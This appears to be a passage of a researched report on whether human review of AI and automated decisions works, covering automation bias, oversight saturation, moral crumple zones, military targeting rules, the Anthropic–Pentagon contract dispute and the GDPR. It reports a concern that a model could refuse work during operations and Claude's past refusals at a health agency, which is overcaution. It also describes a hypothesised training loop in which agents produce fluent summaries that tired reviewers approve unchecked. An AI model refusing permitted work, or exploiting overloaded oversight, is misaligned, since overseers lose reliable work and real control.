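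The direction in which people changed their answers is better evidence that knowledge helps. Horowitz and Kahn compared switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from right to wrong. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. However, very few participants had expert knowledge, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

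Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when the analysis included only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores.

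The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues plausibly suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they didn't compare cadets with and without it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, so they had had more time to get used to AI. And the test was easier than an officer's real work, because it was a classroom exercise with no fatigue, no enemy and no chance to make omission errors. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also trained soldiers, but they had learned, among other things, to trust the system.

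### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake is to ignore a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" of automation, and relying on it too much "misuse". Researchers now usually call disuse "algorithm aversion".

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment. By their count, the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. If so, military training did not reduce undue distrust.

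But those figures probably overstate the problem. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 trials. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, which is close to that total, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

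They cite the *Vincennes* as a real example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the Iranian airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, and there is little sign that the crew considered the system's correct altitude reading and decided not to trust it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey provide stronger evidence in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to forecast business students' performance from their admissions data and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants could base their bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

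The forecasters may have behaved differently from Skitka's students, who also knew that their aid made mistakes, because they had to decide openly whether to rely on the model and had time to think about its record. Skitka's students were busy, and following the aid was less work than checking it. People are more likely to trust a machine too much than too little when they are busy and its answer is the easiest one to accept. Undue distrust is more likely when they have already committed to an answer, feel sure of their own ability or have recently seen the machine fail.

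False alarms can also teach people to ignore a machine. Suppose that 1% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and its software flags 95% of the frauds and 5% of the honest payments. Out of 10,000 payments, it flags 95 frauds and 495 honest payments, so about five alarms in six are false. A clerk who learns this from experience may start to dismiss alarms without much thought. The clerk may also assume that unflagged payments are safe, and so miss the other five frauds.

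## Why do organisations remove reviewers, or keep them only in name?

An organisation whose reviewers miss errors could give them more time, better information or fewer other tasks. These changes cost money and slow decisions down. Organisations that want to act faster, spend less or handle more cases have reasons to cut back on review instead, even if nobody there thinks it is useless.

### Speed, cost and volume

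Approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the other steps in a process get faster. Suppose a programmer needs 16 hours to repair a security hole and a colleague needs 20 minutes to approve the repair. The approval is about 2% of the total time. If software writes the same repair in ten seconds, those 20 minutes become about 99%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, protect and attack software, predicts that organisations will treat such a step as a bottleneck and remove it.

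The delay matters most when a rival doesn't wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) forecasts that companies will replace human managers with AI because keeping them would put the companies at an immediate economic disadvantage, and that competitors will then need more AI just to keep pace. Armed forces reason similarly. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo that "speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that a country which restrains its own military AI puts itself at a disadvantage for little humanitarian benefit unless it can verify that its rivals accept the same limits.

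Competition doesn't explain every case. Nobody was racing the Australian government to send out debt letters, for example.

Even an organisation with no rivals can save money by removing reviewers. If a reviewer costs €60 an hour and spends five minutes on each case, each review costs €5. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the organisation pays €1,000 for every error caught. If the software improves to one error in 1,000 cases, that cost rises to €10,000, even if the reviewer stays just as alert. At some point it is reasonable to stop paying for review, but an organisation that counts only its own losses will stop too early. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test, the patient loses $350 and the insurer saves it. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to look for the mistake unless it fears appeals, lawsuits or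 bad publicity.

A rise in volume can weaken review without anyone deciding to weaken it. The average time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. Five reviewers with seven hours a day for casework have 2,100 minutes between them:

| Recommendations per day | Reviewers | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 5 | 10 |
| 2,100 | 5 | 1 |
| 2,100 | 50 | 10 |

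If recommendations rise tenfold and the staff stays the same, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each case. The written policy still requires a human to approve every case, and the log shows that one did. To keep spending ten minutes on each case, the organisation would have to hire 45 more people, let a backlog build up, or leave 1,890 cases a day unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

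The same thing happened to a lesser degree at the software company that He and colleagues followed. Each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many changes as before, yet the share of changes that no person reviewed still rose.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* how overloaded reviewers could also make the software harder to review. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired user approves whatever reads fluently. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next user will look even less closely. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk and do not show it occurring in a deployed agent.

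### Oversight as reassurance

Once review has become a formality, dropping it would save even more money, but keeping a human reviewer makes a system easier to defend. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" because they keep up the appearance of control.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility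 from the leaders and vendors who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade because, read literally, they stop applying as soon as an official clicks to confirm. Policies that call for "meaningful" input are meant to prevent this, but none of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*. In this 2016 case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and relied on judges to override bad scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that is not allowed to change any sentence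 has no use.

That criticism goes slightly too far, because a score can be one factor among several and still decide the outcome of a few cases. But Green is right that the judges' discretion did not answer the court's doubts about the software. In the American studies that Green cites, judges often overrode such tools to detain people, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

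Agencies can also describe the same software differently when promoting it and when defending it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics pointed to its limitations, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" for its staff to review.

There is clear evidence of how officials justify these systems, but weaker evidence of what oversight rules cause. Green did not compare agencies that must keep a reviewer with agencies that need not. Without such a rule, some agencies might still have bought the same software and run it with nobody checking, as happened with Robodebt. Reviewers also sometimes succeed. A study Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Rather than leave decisions to the machine, Green would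 require an agency to publish evidence that an algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. The person had limited control over what happened but was nearest to the machine when it went wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the person's expense. In a hypothetical example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, and the hospital blames the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

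One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off, and two junior pilots who were used to monitoring automated aircraft had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. American news reports on the official investigation focused on the crew, although Airbus had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

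Elish argues that aviation rules encourage this. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had not prepared its crews. The presiding judge said nothing could be held against the pilots. The official investigation had counted pilot error among several causes, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian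 grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Each company was fined €225,000, which together comes to less than €2,000 per death. Both said they would appeal.

The verdict limits Elish's argument but does not refute it. Elish wrote about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and expected crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident. Tempe's police chief, for example, suggested soon after the Uber crash that the company was probably not at fault. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press did not report the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer.

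People also tend to blame the human when news coverage hasn't influenced them. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, but weren't told which member had caused the problem. On a 100-point scale, they assigned a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined being the employee. The effect seemed to occur because they saw the AI as less free to choose its actions. The scenarios were imaginary and the blame had no consequences, so the experiments don't show how courts or employers behave.

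The first known arrest in the United States due to faulty facial recognition, a wrongful arrest in Detroit, fits both Elish's account and Green's. Police relied solely on a match that was clearly wrong. The software's suppliers blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, whose department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet, as Green points out, the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means a detective has to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The officers deserved some of the blame because they could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the software.

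In other cases the human operators were not blamed. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed procedure. A signature can also expose an organisation instead of protecting it. Because a GMAC employee had signed sworn statements about mortgages, lawyers could question the employee about them, and the answers helped to reveal that nobody was checking the documents. Patients can sue Cigna for letting software decide because its health plans promised that a medical director would do so. In both cases outsiders could hold the company to the oversight it had promised, but only after the harm had occurred.

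### The case for removing the human

An organisation might do better with no reviewer than with one who catches few errors and may take the blame for the rest. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this argument about decisions to kill in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy. Santoro opposes relying on a human to override the system at the last moment, but not human involvement in general.

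Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person on the spot can interpret context. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be carrying either explosives or a family. The context includes how the van moves and whether that is normal for the area. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue make unreliable.

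Any rule for attacking vans also has to balance two kinds of error, missing a real threat and killing people who pose none. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should choose this balance in advance, because individual soldiers under pressure will each choose differently. People would then set the system's limits before a battle and watch for signs of malfunction during it, but would not review each shot.

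Evidence from outside war supports parts of this argument. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. During the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, the automatic safety system started emergency pumps, but operators misread the situation and shut them off. Poor instruments misled them, so Elish reasonably objects that the press blamed them too much, but leaving the pumps running would still have been better.

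Software also applies the same rule at the end of a night shift as at the start, and its designers can test it on thousands of past cases before anyone depends on it. If it would kill fewer civilians than a tired officer, requiring the officer's approval would lead to more civilian deaths.

### Replies that evidence could settle

Whether machines make fewer mistakes than people in combat is an empirical question, and Santoro gives no accuracy figures. Küsters and Conradie found no evidence that AI targeting, as armies now use it, has reduced civilian casualties. Part of their case rests on early claims, which later reporting has not confirmed, that Claude identified the Minab school as a target. Armies also publish so little that outsiders might miss any improvement.

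Even a better average can hide errors that all fall on the same group. Suppose an army has to classify 10,000 vehicles, including 100 ambulances of an unfamiliar type. Officers working separately misjudge 3% of the vehicles at random, while software misjudges only 1% but gets every one of those ambulances wrong:

| | Total errors | Ambulances misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 300 | About 3 |
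| Software | 100 | 100 |

The software makes a third as many mistakes but would attack every ambulance. Robodebt's averaging rule likewise repeated one mistake for people with irregular earnings. A single correction can fix all the errors that share a cause, and people with the same training or the same faulty records make shared errors too. Testers can measure how badly a given system's errors cluster only if they break its results down by type of case. Santoro's monitors might spot the pattern, but perhaps only after the software had attacked a dozen ambulances.

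Performance may also fall in conditions the designers did not foresee. Elish notes that most accidents involve such conditions. Santoro answers that a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better in a situation that a model trained on extensive data cannot handle. The crash of Flight 447 supports that answer, since the pilots failed to recover from a stall after the automation disengaged.

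But the answer assumes that the person has no more information than the system and must decide at once. At Minab, a reviewer could have looked up the building online, and the strike could have waited. A soldier who is unsure about the van may be able to ask someone or wait for a second look. Designers can make software hold fire on unfamiliar objects, but this works only if the software classifies them as unfamiliar. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile, not as an unknown object. Santoro's case is therefore strong when an operator has a few seconds and only the machine's data, but much weaker when there is time to check other sources.

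### Replies that accuracy cannot settle

Some people believe that a human must judge each killing, however accurate the machine is. This is a moral claim, so a lower error rate would not refute it. Khyati Singh argues in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI must never be the final legal arbiter of an attack, and that an operator must be free to reject even a recommendation with high statistical confidence. Green similarly argues that individual justice in public administration requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context.

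If attacks with human approval killed 30 people by mistake and the machine alone would have killed 20, anyone who holds this view would have to explain why human judgement justified ten more deaths. They could answer that killing someone when nobody has considered whether that person should die is a separate wrong. By that reasoning, nominal sign-off is also wrong, because an officer who checks only that a voice on the phone is male hasn't considered whether the person should die.

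How to balance missed threats against dead civilians is also a moral choice, even when commanders make it in advance and engineers write it into software. Santoro wants everyone in the chain to answer for their part, with harsher consequences for an engineer who ignored a known fault than for one who made an honest mistake. That would be fairer than leaving the whole legal burden on an operator who, as Singh puts it, could not realistically predict or prevent the outcome. It is unclear whether armies and courts would enforce this, and the Air France case is not encouraging, since it took almost 17 years to convict the companies.

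## What human role do military rules require?

The law of armed conflict places its duties on the people who plan and decide attacks, whatever software they use. But it does not require a person to approve every shot, and neither does US policy. Both give commanders wide discretion over how much human involvement is enough.

### Duties before an attack

The most detailed rules are in Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined it, but they accept that its core principles bind them as customary law. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to respect the other two principles.

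Suppose software identifies a warehouse as an ammunition store. The officer planning the strike must do everything feasible to verify that it still is one. If it is, the officer has to weigh the value of destroying the ammunition against the likely deaths of a night guard and a family next door, and consider whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would spare them. If a drone then shows children in the yard and the harm would now be excessive, the officer must call off or suspend the attack. Software can estimate how many people are in the building, but no formula determines when harm is excessive.

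The law sets no minimum review time, though one proposal would require at least five seconds. The existing duty depends on what is feasible, which states generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A 20-second check might therefore be lawful for a crew under rocket fire but not for planners who have had a week. Even an hour's review might not be enough if the reviewer spent it rereading an old record when a recent photograph was available.

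Protocol I also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a building normally used as a school is not serving a military purpose. The Pentagon added a broader presumption of protection to its law-of-war manual in 2023. Such a presumption helps only if someone has a reason to doubt the record, and the reviewers of the Minab target may not have had one.

The human role required for autonomous weapons depends largely on what counts as one attack. A Harpy may circle for hours before it dives into a radar. If the launch is the attack, the commander can verify and weigh everything beforehand, using what is known about the area. If each dive is a separate attack, somebody arguably has to make a new judgement for each one. The advocacy group Article 36 insists on control over "individual attacks" for this reason, but the treaties don't specify how long an attack can last or how much ground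 it can cover.

### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision and later co-wrote the nine-country study of AI advice, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). At UN talks in 2018, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgement does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that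 will then pick its own targets.

The directive still imposes real constraints. As a letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) summarises them, its procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped, and resist enemy manipulation. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing that every weapon goes through, according to a Pentagon statement in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Others are exempt. Applied to systems like those discussed earlier, the rules work roughly as follows:

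| System | How the directive treats it | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Software like Maven that recommends targets | Not a weapon system | No |
| A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | Usually not |
| A Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship while an operator watches | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| A Harpy-type munition that searches an area | Autonomous | Yes |

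The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A legislative measure listed in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

The first row shows the biggest gap. Software that nominates a thousand buildings needs no senior review under this directive, because a person formally selects each target and a different system drops the bomb. The law of armed conflict and ordinary targeting procedures still apply to those strikes. But the directive's special safeguards depend on whether a person picks the target, not on how well that person can check the software's suggestion.

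CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would cover software that makes the decision, but it's less clear how it would treat software that only recommends, since almost any intelligence database influences the choice of targets. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

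### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying it. Commanders remain accountable for lawful use, and systems must be reliable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't say whether the updated directive should keep the phrase about appropriate human judgement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition without approving anything in advance.

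Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent such incidents, including those caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software. A late update could mean that officials took such concerns seriously or that they missed a short deadline, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

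### When AI starts the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June, in an article republished by NDTV. The doctrine describes today's systems as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

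The first change would put the person on the loop, and the second would take them out of it.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes current practice, while the disputed passages are in a chapter about the future, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine. But the assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon didn't define "critical" and a statement to a journalist doesn't bind a future commander.

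The doctrine is more cautious than those passages suggest. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but leaves the ethical guidelines to others. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The new edition also has more on protecting civilians. Doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, so a system that chose and attacked targets by itself would still need to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

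Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field such systems in large numbers. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders want to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operational by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if the legislation doesn't pass.

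The mission in the memo is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly. People could pilot many of these remotely, so the command would not in itself take people out of the loop. But if one officer supervises 50 drones instead of flying one, it will become harder for that officer to keep approving each attack.

### Setting a human role by contract

American policy permits autonomous weapons, so a supplier that objects to them can try to forbid that use in its contract, as Anthropic did with Claude. The dispute that followed shows what such a clause can do and how easily a government can resist it.

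US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records each side's arguments.

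Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would not hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. When it refused, he declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation the Pentagon can use to exclude suppliers from contracts, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

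The two sides disagreed about whether the clause would have put Anthropic in the chain of command. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If the Pentagon had needed to make such a call during a battle, Hegseth's objection would have been reasonable. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

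The clause would have been hard to enforce in any case. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and could not change the model or switch it off after delivery, so it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to comply.

A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would also have done little for the reviewers in earlier sections. It requires a person to make the final decision to attack, but it doesn't set how long that person must spend or what evidence they must see. Under it, Maven could have gone on using Claude to summarise intelligence for officers who approved targets in seconds. Villar makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's red line.

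### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad intent needed? | Yes | No |
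| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

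The courts also disagreed about the danger. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and the San Francisco judge found little left besides a complaint about trust. The appeals court accepted a broader worry that the company's training might make a model refuse to work during an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of important operations failing this way. Claude had refused some requests from a government health agency in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

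The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts for now. The San Francisco court's injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

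Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes that such requests usually fail, but thinks this one has better prospects than most because of the dissent and the conflicting decision in California.

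Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only stop the government from punishing it in these ways. The San Francisco judge acknowledged that the Pentagon could still buy from a company with no such clause. NSPM-11 makes contractual limits harder to obtain because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

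### Britain's position

In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement may come through a weapon's design and the limits on its use so, like the American phrase, the standard doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

Britain may be loosening its policy. The Financial Times learned that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, but this one-line mention is thin evidence. Britain's diplomatic position is better documented. It did not join the 50 states that called for treaty negotiations in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

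### The Geneva conference

Those states hoped to get their mandate in November, at a conference in Geneva of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They planned for experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year. At the conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

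Russia did most of the blocking. It held up the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

Accounts of the American role differ. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Diplomats told The Guardian they thought the Russians had stalled in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, preferring to let each state apply existing law. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the same Guardian report, it had also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate.

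By the same account, more than 100 states wanted new law, and China, Iran and Ukraine were among those willing to support a new protocol. The positions of France and Germany are less clear, because two summaries of The Guardian's reporting differ. Bot Mutiny lists them among the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October, but RBC-Ukraine lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as favouring a non-binding agreement. The two governments may have changed their positions, or they may have been willing to negotiate without committing to a binding result.

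The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and restricting the rest. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed less favorably.

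The agreement does not settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Even if the experts finish on time, a later meeting must adopt their text by consensus, which gives Russia or any other party another chance to block it.

It also leaves open how far the rules should cover decision-support systems. The UN experts' draft would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, but American and Russian delegates had that requirement removed in September, according to RBC-Ukraine. The requirement would have applied to software like Lavender and Maven, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover. But unless the text also defined what counts as a check, an officer who only listened for a male voice could claim to have checked the target.

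### The nuclear exception

The United States, Britain, France and China have been much more explicit about the human role in using nuclear weapons than conventional ones. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar joint commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments rather than a treaty.

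The difference is understandable. A nuclear launch is a single decision that leaders want to keep for themselves, and a launch based on a false alarm could kill millions of people. A war with drones may involve hundreds of attacks a day, so a promise to keep a person in the loop for each one would burden armies far more.

Even the nuclear commitments address who decides but don't guarantee that the decision will be well informed. A president told that missiles are on their way may have only a few minutes to respond and little information beyond the warning system's output.

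## What do civil laws count as real human involvement?

At least in Europe, civil law defines a human reviewer's duties in more detail than military law does. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

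Companies and public bodies may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. They must then provide safeguards, which generally include letting the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

### The word "solely"

If a bank's software refuses a loan and nobody looks at the application, Article 22 applies. But if a clerk has to click "confirm" before the refusal goes out, the bank can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and so needs neither an exception nor the safeguards. Green criticised this loophole.

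European data protection authorities tried to close the gap in guidelines they finalised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring that the human role be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to a passage from the guidelines quoted on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, which a clerk who sees only the software's score cannot do.

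The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published more detailed guidance in July 2025. It requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Such guidance does not bind the courts, which have had to work out what evidence a company needs.

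### Uber's risk team

The best-known test of a human reviewer involved four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. According to Uber, employees on a risk team in Kraków then investigated each alert, and two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. As described, this arrangement met the European guidelines.

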